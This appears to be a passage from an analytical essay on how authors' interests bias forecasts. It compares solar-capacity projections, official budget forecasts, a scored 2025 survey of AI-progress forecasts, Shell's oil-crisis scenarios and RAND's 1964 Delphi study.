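Greenpeace had an obvious stake in the future of solar power. Its 2010 scenario was a joint project with the European Renewable Energy Council, an industry body, and Teske, Zervos and colleagues (2010), in *energy [r]evolution*, summarise it for American readers. They worked backwards from a 2050 target for carbon dioxide emissions, took the growth rates in their "advanced" version from the industry's own projections, and finished with a list of policy demands. For comparison they used a reference case from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments.

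The table compares these and later projections of world solar capacity with actual capacity. The actual figure for 2025 comes from *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026).

| Projection | Year projected | Gigawatts | Actual | Projected as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA reference case, 2009 | 2020 | 80 | 773 | 10% |
| Greenpeace basic, 2010 | 2020 | 335 | 773 | 43% |
| Greenpeace advanced, 2010 | 2020 | 439 | 773 | 57% |
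| IEA New Policies, 2016 | 2025 | 715 | 2,953 | 24% |
| IEA Stated Policies, 2020 | 2025 | 1,319 | 2,953 | 45% |
| BloombergNEF, 2020 | 2025 | 1,534 | 2,953 | 52% |
| Greenpeace advanced, 2015 | 2025 | 2,000 | 2,953 | 68% |
| LUT University, 2017 | 2025 | 3,513 | 2,953 | 119% |
| LUT University, 2019 | 2025 | 1,628 | 2,953 | 55% |

Greenpeace was much closer than the IEA in both years, but still too cautious. RenewEconomy's *Graph of the Day* describes a comparison by the consultancy Meister, which likewise found that only the most aggressive projections, such as Greenpeace's, came close on solar and wind. Researchers at LUT University in Finland, who model a world powered entirely by renewables, were too high in 2017, then cut their figure by more than half and ended up too low.

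Part of the gap may arise because Jäger-Waldau counts the nominal output of the panels, while energy modellers usually count what reaches the grid, which is lower. He uses a factor of 1.4 to convert between the two for Chinese targets. If that factor applied worldwide and every projection counted grid capacity, the comparable figure for 2025 would be about 2,100 gigawatts. Greenpeace's projection would then be almost exactly right and LUT's 2017 figure far too high, but the IEA's 2016 figure would still be only a third of the outcome.

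Auke Hoekstra, a colleague of Craig's co-author Jonathan Koomey, produced a graph for several years that shows the IEA's mistake. Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then assumed that annual installations would stay flat. Sympathy for fossil fuels may not explain this error. pv magazine reports on a review of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 that found its projections of total energy demand largely accurate, and BloombergNEF, which sells research to investors in clean energy, made the same kind of error. In 2019 BloombergNEF forecast 124 to 157 gigawatts of new solar for 2021 and later raised this to 160 to 209, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The IEA's main scenarios also leave out policies that governments have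 yet to announce, so they are projections and not forecasts of what governments will do.

Greenpeace was less accurate where the outcomes it hoped for depended on governments. Greenpeace's *energy [r]evolution* booklet on the same 2010 scenario showed world carbon dioxide emissions peaking in 2015 and renewables supplying 38% of electricity by 2020. Emissions kept rising after 2015, and renewables fell well short of 38%.

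Greenpeace's grading of its own work also needs checking. Teske and colleagues report that their 2007 edition projected 156 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2010, and that the world had 158 by the end of 2009. Elsewhere in the same document, they give 158 gigawatts as the figure for wind power alone. The forecast may well have been good, but as they describe it, they are comparing projected renewable capacity with actual wind capacity.

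### Government budgets

Governments benefit from optimistic budget forecasts because they can avoid raising taxes or cutting spending if the deficit is forecast to disappear. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. The table gives the average amount by which the forecasts were too optimistic.

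| Years ahead | Budget balance, % of GDP | Economic growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in these averages, so if the mistakes are honest, the averages should be near zero over a long enough period. But a worldwide recession can make many honest forecasters look biased at once, and the 2008–2009 recession probably inflated Frankel's figures. That recession does not easily explain why the bias depends on what a government had to gain.

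Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and Frankel found their forecasts more biased than those of other countries. A later paper, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, reports that most of them kept forecasting deficits below the limit even while they were exceeding it. Governments seem to have met the rule by changing the forecast instead of the budget. The incentive may have worked the other way in Canada, where the government forecast larger deficits than occurred from 1994 to 2004, perhaps because it had promised a balanced budget and wanted a margin of safety.

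Chile protects its forecasters from political pressure, and its forecasts showed no optimism, underestimating growth by 0.8 points one year ahead. One country could be a coincidence, but Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026), in *Does oversight pay off*, studied 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019, some of which set up independent budget watchdogs at different times. Errors in government forecasts of growth, revenue and spending fell when countries set up these watchdogs. This is better evidence than the energy record of how forecasters' interests affect their forecasts, because it shows what happens when incentives change within the same country.

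Overoptimistic growth forecasts explain only part of the budget error. Frankel found that each point of growth above or below the forecast moved the budget balance by about half a point. A growth error of 1.8 points would therefore account for roughly 0.9 points of the 1.5-point budget error at three years. Some of the rest may arise because governments publish their target deficit and then spend more than they planned.

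### Forecasts of AI in 2025

No published study appears to have made the ideal comparison, which would put the same questions about 2025 and 2026 to laboratory staff, campaigners, investors and independent forecasters, then score each group. The closest is a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress over 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed it with AI Digest, which ran the survey, and the AI Futures Project, which had an obvious interest in the result.

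Most respondents were early in their careers and had some experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If worry about AI leads people to exaggerate its progress, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

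| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
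| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated one of five test scores, and their forecast of the companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They most clearly overestimated how much the public would share their concern.

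The revenue forecasts missed partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The later group scored slightly better on the test questions, but if the two groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. This evidence gives readers no reason to discount a one-year forecast of test scores because its author expects powerful AI soon.

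That doesn't settle which group is right about the longer term. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree more about how much the scores mean than about how fast they will rise. It is Erdil who expects human-level AI to take decades, so having a financial stake in AI does not always go with predicting that it will arrive early.

If people are well calibrated, their 80% ranges should contain the true answer 80% of the time. Between 70% and 87% of the respondents' ranges did so for the five tests, but only 58% did for revenue. Fewer than half the respondents gave ranges, and all the respondents had chosen to take part in a survey that AI Digest advertised mainly to its own followers. Scores on the five tests also tend to rise together, so good forecasts of them do not count as five separate successes. A survey for 2026 is open, but nobody can score it until the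 year ends.

### Former laboratory staff

SE Gyges doubts that Kokotajlo left OpenAI's assumptions behind when he left the company, but does not accuse him of dishonesty or of writing for pay. A company that depends on investors gives more time and money to work that makes its technology look promising, so favourable facts circulate without anyone planning it. An employee who reads them all critically has still seen a biased selection, like the councillors with the five highest water levels.

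Gyges supposes that Kokotajlo spent years at OpenAI thinking about how the company could win a race, and notes that *AI 2027* is about a race led by a company much like OpenAI. The story depends on several open questions, such as whether high test scores mean that AI can speed up research. Gyges argues that *AI 2027* nearly always chooses the answer worth most to OpenAI, too often for it to be chance.

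Neel Nanda objected that Kokotajlo had expressed broadly similar views before he joined OpenAI, and that most of the main authors had never worked at an AI laboratory. Kokotajlo's well-regarded 2021 scenario also predates his time at OpenAI. Gyges replied that Kokotajlo probably did not yet hold the specific views in *AI 2027*, including its technical path and business setting. He added that he would have much the same criticism of the text if its lead author had never worked at OpenAI, because the company's beliefs have spread through the industry.

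This reply makes the argument harder to test. If outsiders have absorbed the same beliefs, they and former staff will make similar forecasts whether the beliefs are right or wrong, so the only test is to compare forecasts with what happens. The 2025 survey allows a small test of this kind. Many respondents worked in AI, and few beliefs would help OpenAI more than an exaggerated idea of its future revenue, yet the respondents' revenue forecasts were far too low. That is evidence against generally inflated expectations in 2025. It doesn't show whether *AI 2027* is right about AI speeding up AI research, the claim most important to its story.

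### Interest, knowledge and who enters a field

Suppose that staff at AI laboratories expect human-level AI in 2030 on average, and outsiders expect it in 2038. The staff may be influenced by their shares in the company, they may have seen systems that the public has not, or the laboratories may attract people who already expected AI to arrive early. Any of these would produce the same eight-year gap.

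Earlier forecasts by the same people would help separate the effect of hiring from the effect of working there. If the staff had said 2031 before they joined, seven of the eight years would come from who applied and was hired, and only one from working there. That one year could reflect either interest or inside knowledge. Over many forecasts, knowledge should make people more accurate, while interest should push them in the direction that suits their employer, whether or not it is true. The two are hard to tell apart when the truth suits the employer, as it did with AI revenue in 2025.

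The same problem affects the campaigners' victories in energy. People who think solar power has great potential are more likely to join a campaign for it, and may have learned more about it than a general forecaster has. Lovins and Greenpeace also made forecasts near one end of the range, and in both cases the outcome was near that end. Nuclear advocates expected high demand for electricity and were wrong. The economist William Stanley Jevons, quoted by Craig and colleagues, warned in 1865 that England's dependence on coal would lead to the country's decline, and the discovery of oil helped to prove him wrong. Advocates often make extreme forecasts, so when events are extreme, some advocate will usually have predicted them.

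### How much to take off

Budgeting is the only one of these fields where a reader can correct for the forecaster's self-interest by a specific amount. If a government without an independent watchdog forecasts a deficit of 1% of GDP in three years, 2.5% is a better first guess. The correction should be close to zero for a country like Chile, and it may need to go the other way for a government anxious not to miss a target.

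In energy, the official forecasts were further off than the campaigners', and they missed in both directions. The government forecasts of American energy use were 67% and 95% too high, while the IEA's 2016 projection of solar capacity was too low by a factor of about four. Neither correction can safely be applied to new forecasts. Jäger-Waldau reports that expectations for the solar market in 2026 range from a decline to modest growth, so automatically quadrupling the official figure now could be badly wrong.

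Lovins and Greenpeace were more accurate than official bodies about what technology could do, and too optimistic about how quickly societies would give up fossil fuels. Two campaigns are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an advocate's technical claims deserve more trust than predictions that people will act as the advocate wants.

The record of AI forecasts does not justify applying a fixed discount to those made by campaigners, investors or laboratory staff. Until someone scores these groups separately over several years, readers have to estimate a likelihood ratio for each author and rely more on evidence that anyone can check.

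## The record of Shell's scenarios

Even without a standard rule for how much to discount an author's claims, a reader can look at what the author wrote before. Few scenario writers have a longer record than Shell. Its planners have produced scenarios since the late 1960s, a former chief economist kept the scenario books, and historians have read Wack's papers at Oxford. Shell also has an interest in what people believe about energy, since it sells oil and gas.

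### What Wack said Shell foresaw

In October 1973, Arab oil producers restricted supply in response to American and British support for Israel in the Yom Kippur War. Prices rose about fourfold (Turnbull, 2022, *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*). The belief that Shell saw this coming comes mainly from two articles that Wack published in 1985, after he retired.

Wack explains that his team began by asking what each oil-exporting country wanted. Demand was growing so fast that only the Middle East could meet it. Indonesia had a large population and needed a great deal of money, but did not have enough oil. Saudi Arabia had the oil but could not usefully spend all the money from selling it, and would do better to leave some in the ground. The team concluded that the big producers would sooner or later hold back output, and that prices would then jump.

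In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. In three of them, supply broke down in 1975, when the oil companies and producing countries were due to renegotiate their agreement on the producers' share of revenue. They differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody solved the problem. In the other three, the world had enough oil. The team wrote those mainly to show managers how much would have to go right for this to happen. One of them, the "three-miracles" scenario, required explorers to find huge reserves in every region at once and producing countries to pump as much as consumers wanted. It also required that no war or accident interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity.

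A set of scenarios that includes both a crisis and no crisis can never be wrong, but Wack's team told managers which kind they believed, so it is fair to judge them on it. They were right on the main point. They did not predict the war, but they understood why a war would do so much damage in a market without spare capacity. Wack also admits that they did not know when the break would come or how high prices would go. He became known for more foresight than this, and the business journalist Art Kleiner called his article about him "The Man Who Saw the Future".

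BP also saw trouble ahead. Turnbull notes that it gave the British government a similar warning, and Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, reports that a BP study had already foreseen that the OPEC cartel would constrain supply. Shell's foresight is therefore weaker evidence for scenario planning than it would be if every other oil company had been taken by surprise. Some of Shell's advantage may have come from being in the oil business.

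### The prices in the scenario books

Wack's article gives few prices. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974 and worked in the scenario team, supplies them in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). He goes through the scenario books one by one, often citing page numbers. The table combines his figures with Wack's and Turnbull's. Its fourth row comes from a policy unit inside the British government that included several people from Shell.

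| Date | Who | When the break would come | Highest price per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Shell study | – | $2.75 by 1975, $3.50 by 1985 |
| Autumn 1971 | Warning to the British prime minister | In 10 to 25 years | – |
| September 1972 to January 1973 | Shell's crisis scenarios | 1975, or at least before 1980 | $6.15 |
| May 1973 | British policy unit's worst case | Soon | $9 |
| Outcome | | October 1973 | About $9 to $12 |

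The outcome is a range because the sources describe it differently. The policy unit started from a price of $2.20, which a fourfold rise takes to $8.80. Jefferson writes that the rise was in line with the $10 to $12 he had expected. Across this range, the $2.75 that Shell's 1971 study gave as the highest price for 1975 was less than a third of what oil soon cost. The highest price Shell gave in January 1973 was between half and 70% of it. The 1971 study's title refers to the producing governments' "take" from each barrel, which is only part of the price. If the $2.75 was a forecast of the take, it was somewhat less wrong than Jefferson suggests.

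A scenario can get the price of oil badly wrong and still lead to the right decision. Suppose an oil field in a politically safe country costs $5 a barrel to develop and run. It loses money at $2.75, makes a profit at $6.15 and a large one at $10. A manager who believed the $6.15 scenario would have been right to develop the field, even though the scenario underestimated the price by nearly $4. Shell's planners also worked out how much the company would regret preparing for a break that then took another five or fifteen years to arrive, which is a sensible way to plan for an event whose date nobody knows.

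The planners' most direct warning came in May 1973, five months before the embargo. In a 38-page report, largely the work of Guy Jillings, they described a single scenario that threatened "the well-being and progress of the industrialised world". They admitted that it rested on an extreme assumption, but urged governments to attend to it at once. Anyone who acted on the report would have had a useful head start, though five months is very little time to change a country's energy supply.

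### Reactors, the Shah and solar panels

Shell's planners did much worse with nuclear power. In one of their 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear energy took a far larger share of the market. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf's nuclear business, which was developing a gas-cooled reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back Shell's half in 1981.

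In January 1976 the planners still expected nuclear power to approach 50% of electricity generation by 1990. It has never supplied even a fifth of the world's electricity. Although the same book included a "nuclear disappointment" case much closer to what happened, the planners should be scored on the outcome they said they expected, just as they deserve credit for having backed the oil crisis. By June 1978 they had changed their minds, because reactors took too long to build.

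The next oil shock came in 1979, when a revolution overthrew the Shah of Iran. Jefferson recalls that this possibility occurred to him in March 1976, and that only one colleague on the team agreed. The 1978 scenario book mentioned only a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. Jefferson also says that Wack and Newland, Shell's two senior scenario planners, were too slow to prepare for the collapse in prices that followed in the 1980s. According to a more flattering account in the *Harvard Business Review*'s introduction to Wack's article, Shell sold its surplus oil in 1981 while its rivals were still stockpiling.

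Jefferson is an interested witness too. He declares no conflict of interest, but he is judging a team he belonged to and settling arguments he took part in, and by his account he was usually right. Readers can check his quotations against the scenario books, but they mostly have to take his word for his hunches. One hunch has some outside support. He says he gave the $10 to $12 estimate to David Barran, who chaired Shell's British parent company. Turnbull found that in October 1971 Barran warned the government of prices similar to the policy unit's later figures, the highest of which was $9, well above anything in Shell's own January 1971 study.

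Shell's planners were right about solar power in 1977. They expected it to be the only alternative to oil whose costs would fall steeply, but to have no major impact before the first few decades of the twenty-first century. Their successors in 2001 were less accurate. In their scenario "Dynamics as Usual", wind and solar power grew by about 20% a year for two decades, then the expansion of renewables stalled and solar power gained only in niche markets. But the world's solar capacity almost quadrupled between 2020 and 2025.

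Jefferson reviews Shell's scenarios from 2008 onwards and finds that new technology has spread at about the fastest rate they allowed for, while governments have acted at about the slowest. Lovins and Greenpeace also expected governments to act faster than they did, although their interests were opposed to Shell's. Over-optimism about political action may therefore have a cause other than the author's interest.

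### A warning to the prime minister

Wack writes that Shell decided to advise the governments of the main oil-consuming countries informally about what it saw coming. Turnbull used British government archives to find out what this involved. In autumn 1971, Barran and Victor Rothschild told the prime minister, Edward Heath, that a major world energy crisis lay ten to twenty-five years ahead. Rothschild had recently retired as Shell's research director and now ran the Central Policy Review Staff, a small unit that advised Heath and the cabinet. Its members included Tony Fish, a Shell chemist and strategist, and later Ian Read, whom Shell had lent to the government. Two former members recalled an almost continuous line of colleagues from the oil companies.

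Shell had a stake in these conversations because its planners feared that if producing countries gained the upper hand, consuming countries would regulate the oil companies or take them over. Turnbull argues that Shell warned governments early so that they would choose a response that did Shell less harm. The May 1973 report recommended that consuming countries waste less energy and develop alternatives to oil, to show the producers that their customers had other options. This advice suited Shell quite well, because lower demand would have weakened both OPEC and the argument for nationalisation. Readers who missed this would probably have found the advice more believable, since an oil company that asks people to use less oil seems to be speaking against its interest.

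The Treasury and the Department of Trade and Industry expected oil prices to fall. In November 1971 Rothschild wrote a gloomy briefing, which Heath shelved for fear it would confuse ministers, but the following spring Heath let Rothschild's unit prepare its own report on energy. In the report, which the unit finished in May 1973, the price of oil rose from $2.20 a barrel to $3.75 in the "EASY" case, $6 in "SCARCE" and $9 in "CRISIS". At a private meeting in Downing Street, Rothschild told ministers that they had to enter "the world of futurology", where prices might quadruple, as they did within months.

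The people with links to Shell were right about the price of oil, while the departments, whose stake was less obvious, were wrong. A government that had dismissed the warning because of its source would have made a serious mistake.

The unit recommended that electricity prices reflect costs and that private companies start extracting North Sea oil quickly under a new tax regime. The Department of Trade and Industry preferred to treat that oil as national property. The "CRISIS" case doesn't settle this disagreement. A minister who expected oil at $9 a barrel could just as well have decided that the state should own the fields, since they were about to become much more valuable. An accurate scenario can lend credibility to a policy that doesn't follow from it, so readers should ask whether someone who accepted the scenario but had different interests would support the same policy.

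Shell's ideas also met resistance in Whitehall. George Corti, a Treasury economist, objected that higher prices would not guarantee future supplies and would reduce the government's control over long-term investment. Read admitted that his first draft on saving energy offered "no solution to the immediate crisis". When Jimmy Davidson, Shell's head of planning, briefed officials in December 1973, the head of the civil service slept through most of his talk. Heath froze wages and prices and lost an election two months later. The next government kept controls on energy prices because it feared inflation.

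Turnbull nevertheless links these studies to the privatisation of British electricity in the 1980s, when ministers argued that a free market would use energy most efficiently. Shell may have helped spread this idea, but Turnbull's evidence shows that it had other sources. One official took it from the free-market economist Harry Johnson, and Rothschild had returned from an American holiday impressed by research there on saving energy. Turnbull says that the close relations between Shell and the unit reflected how much the interests of the oil industry and the British state had in common, and were not a conspiracy.

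### Market harmony and state-led decline

After reading the scenario papers at Oxford, Andersson concludes that Shell's scenarios from 1967 onwards all had the same plot. They contrasted a harmonious world of free markets with a world of chaos and decline in which governments took control.

The first pair of scenarios came from an exercise at Kahn's Hudson Institute. In the "Belle Epoque", growth continued, raw materials did not run short, and multinational companies dominated world trade by the end of the century. In the "World of Internal Contradictions", producing countries restricted supply, Western governments intervened, and the big oil companies declined and died. Andersson argues that such stories helped Shell answer OPEC and the Club of Rome, which both described oil as a limited resource. OPEC wanted prices to reflect the future depletion of oil, and the Club of Rome's 1972 report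 *The Limits to Growth* warned that economic growth would run up against physical limits.

Wilkinson and Kupers say that Shell's planners avoided pairing a good future with a bad one, but Andersson's examples suggest that they did not always avoid it. *AI 2027* has a similar pairing, which raises the same question of which futures are missing. In Shell's case, a reader might have asked for a story in which governments took over the oil industry and ran it reasonably well.

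According to Jefferson, when the two worlds reappeared in the October 1974 book, Wack and Newland took the optimistic one seriously, but most of Shell's planning team thought the "World of Internal Contradictions" more realistic. This is evidence of honest disagreement, but it doesn't refute Andersson, because a grim story about state control can work as a warning whether or not its authors expect it to come true.

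Later scenarios fit the pattern less well. In "Scramble" (2008), countries acted separately and took little coordinated action on climate change. In "Sky" (2018), the world met the goals of the Paris climate agreement only because governments introduced effective policies. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), an article co-written by a Shell employee, denies that the company's scenarios express preferences at all. That claim is easier to believe about the recent scenarios than about those in Andersson's archive.

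She also found a 1979 planning document about how to deal with public opposition to large industrial projects. The planners were openly looking for ways to persuade. They wanted to learn where Shell could "overcome firm resistance to a project", and recommended involving local people early so that they would feel they were creating their own future.

The omissions in Shell's early scenarios may matter more than their plots. Andersson found almost nothing in the archive from before the late 1980s about how burning fossil fuels affects the climate. She cautions that this neither proves nor disproves that Shell tried to play down the danger. Jefferson dates Shell's first internal study of the greenhouse effect to November 1985 and mentions a section on climate in a British scenario book the following year. Even by his dates, managers spent well over a decade comparing futures that gave little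 or no space to the most serious long-term threat to their industry. Like the students with the shortened fault trees, they may not have noticed the omission.

### Whether the scenarios changed Shell

A company can foresee a crisis and do nothing about it. According to Turnbull, the historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that Wack's scenarios had much effect on how Shell ran its business, and sees the method more as a product of business schools. On this view, Wack and his associates built his reputation afterwards. In *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), Fosbrook argues more generally that scenarios gained their legitimacy from the rising industry of "thought leaders", whose personal authority reassured companies facing an unknowable future.

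Turnbull welcomes this scepticism but replies that Wack's papers show the forecasts did influence the company. Wack's own evidence only partly supports this. He says that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. The figure is more believable because he was describing a disappointment. It also means that most of the company had not prepared less than a year before the embargo.

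The clearest link between a scenario and a decision is Shell's investment in nuclear reactors. Davidson recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues "resulted directly in the Group's investment in the fields of coal and nuclear". If he is right, the scenarios changed Shell's strategy and Fosbrook's doubt goes too far. But the example doesn't count in the method's favor, because Shell had to give up the reactor business.

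Other examples are more favourable. In the mid-1970s Shell's chemicals planners were considering a major expansion because orders had picked up. Jefferson used the scenario work to persuade them that customers were only restocking. In 1981 he helped stop an expansion of oil refining in Europe. In his experience, the scenario team's main influence was to temper unfounded optimism about large investments. In a book marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with gains "running into the billions of dollars", because the company sold refineries and other installations or chose not to replace them.

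These accounts agree on what the scenarios were good for, but the billions in claimed savings are hard to verify. Calculating them requires estimating what Shell would have built without the scenarios and how much it would have lost. Falling demand after 1973 would have persuaded any oil company to cancel some refineries. The estimate also comes from a company celebrating its own foresight, so it deserves a larger discount than Wack's one-third.

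### The 2026 scenarios

Shell's latest set, *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (January 2026), describes three futures. In "Archipelagos", countries put their own security first, and the world warms by 2.5°C by 2100, compared with 2.2°C in the 2023 version. On its blog, Shell (2026) adds that such a world would probably pass 2°C by the 2060s. "Surge" follows the effects of rapid progress in AI. For "Horizon", Shell started from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and worked out how the world could reach it.

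The three futures differ a good deal in the long run, but in all of them trade in liquefied natural gas grows to about 550 million tonnes a year by 2030, and capturing and storing carbon dioxide becomes a huge industry. Both would suit Shell. In the last quarter of 2025, Shell (2026) reported adjusted earnings of $1,661 million from its Integrated Gas division and $131 million from renewables and related businesses.

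The gas figure may still be right, because gas plants take years to build and those already under construction could determine much of the supply in 2030. That would make the 2030 supply one of Wack's predetermined elements. The three scenarios diverge widely on gas after 2030, so a reader who compares only their endings could easily miss an assumption they all share. Such assumptions are the first thing to check when the author has a stake in them.

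Shell says that the scenarios are not forecasts and not its strategy, and that investors should not rely on them. It also presents them to policymakers. Wood (2026), in *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios*, presented them for Shell at a symposium on energy outlooks run by the International Energy Agency, the International Energy Forum and OPEC. Mahajan (2026), in *Shell Releases India Energy Scenarios Sketch Mapping Three Transition Pathways to 2050*, reports that the company launched an Indian version at a sustainable development summit in New Delhi. Shell can now present its scenarios to many governments at once, whereas Barran had to warn a prime minister in private.

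The company's plans have meanwhile moved away from "Horizon". In March 2024 Shell dropped its 2035 target for cutting emissions and weakened its 2030 goal (Gabbatiss, 2024, *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal*). In February 2026 its chief executive, Wael Sawan, played down the aim of reaching net zero by 2050 (S&P Global, 2026, *Shell casts doubt on net zero 2050 commitment*). He argued that Shell could not separate itself from what the rest of the world was doing. The company also aims to add the equivalent of a million barrels a day of oil and gas by 2030.

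A scenario in which countries fail to limit warming fits Sawan's argument very well, but that doesn't show that Shell's planners wrote it to support his argument. Governments have acted slowly, and planners with no stake in oil might also have raised their estimate of warming.

Campaigners have criticised oil companies' use of scenarios and forecasts for years. Oil Change International's *Don't Believe the Oil Companies' Phoney Forecasts* (2017) accuses the companies of going to great lengths to present their forecasts as objective analysis. In a 2017 shareholder briefing, Greenpeace asked companies to test their plans under "conditions that are actually stressful" instead of best-case assumptions. Both groups want the world to stop using oil, and their criticism long predates the 2026 scenarios.

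Greenpeace's test is still a good one, and anyone can apply it to the 2026 scenarios. "Horizon" would be stressful for a company that is expanding its oil and gas production, so Shell has included a hard case. But Shell describes "Horizon" as technically possible and "not necessarily plausible", while it says the other two scenarios are built on plausible assumptions. Those labels give managers a reason to set the most uncomfortable scenario aside. Wack invented the three miracles to stop managers from believing in the future they preferred, whereas the 2026 labels could encourage them to believe in it.

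### From one company to many

Thousands of organisations have copied the scenario method, which is famous largely because of what one company, Shell, did in the early 1970s. A few companies would have looked far-sighted after 1973 by luck alone, as some writers of bold scenarios do. Comparing many firms guards against this, but firms that can afford a scenario team tend to differ from the rest, which weakens the comparison.

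Suppose that 50 large firms earn 10% a year on their capital and 50 small ones earn 6%, and that using scenarios doesn't affect these returns. If 40 of the large firms and 10 of the small ones use scenarios, the users earn 9.2% on average and the others 6.8%. A survey would then find that scenario users are more profitable, even though scenarios didn't cause the difference. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing firms of similar size, or by following the same firms before and after they adopt the method. They also have to count the firms that tried scenarios and gave them up.

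Wack's figure of one third suggests a test that would avoid much of this difficulty. Some of Shell's operating companies acted on the 1972 scenarios and others did not, although all belonged to the same group and faced the same embargo. If those that acted lost less money in 1974 and 1975 than similar companies that did not, that would be better evidence for scenario planning than the group's later success. Neither Wack nor Jefferson reports how the two sets of companies fared.

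## The record of RAND's forecasts and scenarios

Kahn's scenario method, which Shell adapted, came out of RAND, where other researchers tried to forecast the future directly. They published forecasts with dates, and colleagues later criticised this work in print, so their record is easier to check than Shell's.

### The 1964 Delphi study

RAND's analysts advised on policies that would last for decades, but had almost no tested way of forecasting that far ahead. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi method to collect expert guesses more systematically. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people. The 82 who answered at least one questionnaire included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke; 35 were RAND staff and 7 were RAND consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention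 of war, and weapons.

Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel began by listing inventions that the world needed and seemed feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items and asked how likely each was to arrive in each of several periods. From each answer they worked out the year by which the item had a 50% chance of arriving, then took the median of those years. In the third round they told the panel where it largely agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. In the fourth they shared some of those reasons with the whole panel.

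Some forecasts changed a lot between questionnaires. The science panel's median date for widespread, accepted use of drugs that change personality was 2050 at first, then 2000, and finally 1983. The middle half of the answers spanned 66 years at the start and 20 at the end. But Gordon and Helmer reworded the question twice to make it clearer, and the participants kept changing, so nobody can tell how much of the shift came from good arguments. In five of the six panels, more than two fifths of the participants filled in only one of the four questionnaires.

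### How the forecasts turned out

Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' answers into short descriptions of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. The table gives some of their dated forecasts.

| Forecast | Date given in 1964 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communication | 1968 | In place by 1969 |
| Automatic translating machines in use | By 1984 | Common only after 2000 |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | None so far |
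| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No commercial power station so far |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | None by 2000 |
| People on Mars | By 2000 | None so far |
| World population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | About 6.1 billion |

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own retrospective, is fairly generous. Bauman writes that many of the predictions came true, including artificial organs, oral contraception, automatic translators and robots that replaced workers, but credits them without checking dates. The translators came decades late, and American doctors had already been prescribing the contraceptive pill since 1960. Bauman does admit that the panel was wrong about population, which it expected to reach 8 billion in 2100 but which was already 7.8 billion in 2020.

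Bauman also attributes the idea of controlling gravity to one panellist, but the science panel's median date for it was before 2100, so at least half of those who answered gave it an even chance by then.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) were much harsher than Bauman, finding in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* that seven of eight projections for 2000 had failed. They worked at RAND too, but they were introducing a method to replace Delphi, while Bauman was writing a short popular article about RAND's past. Neither review scored the whole list, and each verdict depends heavily on which forecasts the reviewers picked.

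Gordon and Helmer also described the future with more certainty than the panels had expressed. Most of the dates are years by which a panel thought an event had an even chance of happening, yet Gordon and Helmer wrote that by 1984 a Moon base "will have been established". By the conjunction rule, at least some of the events on a whole list of even chances were almost certain not to happen by their dates, however good the forecasters were.

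Several panels also gave the years by which panellists felt 90% sure an event would have happened, and these allow a fairer test. They were typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% years, so an event with an even chance by 1984, 20 years ahead, should have been about 90% likely by 2000. The Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus had not happened by then either. The space panel was therefore probably overconfident, although these failures are so closely related that they count as little more than one mistake. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panel's near-term forecasts agreed closely, and attributed this to the "rather firm timetable" that the specialists expected to keep. The specialists were in effect forecasting their own plans, which lost much of their funding after the first Moon landings.

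The war panel's median estimate was a 10% chance of a major war within ten years and about a 20% chance within 25. No such war occurred. The panel had considered this the more likely outcome, but a single outcome is not enough to judge the accuracy of its estimates.

### RAND's critique of Delphi

Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their study's questions were ambiguous. They also conceded that they had not pressed dissenters hard enough for reasons, so the average could have hidden a lone correct forecast.

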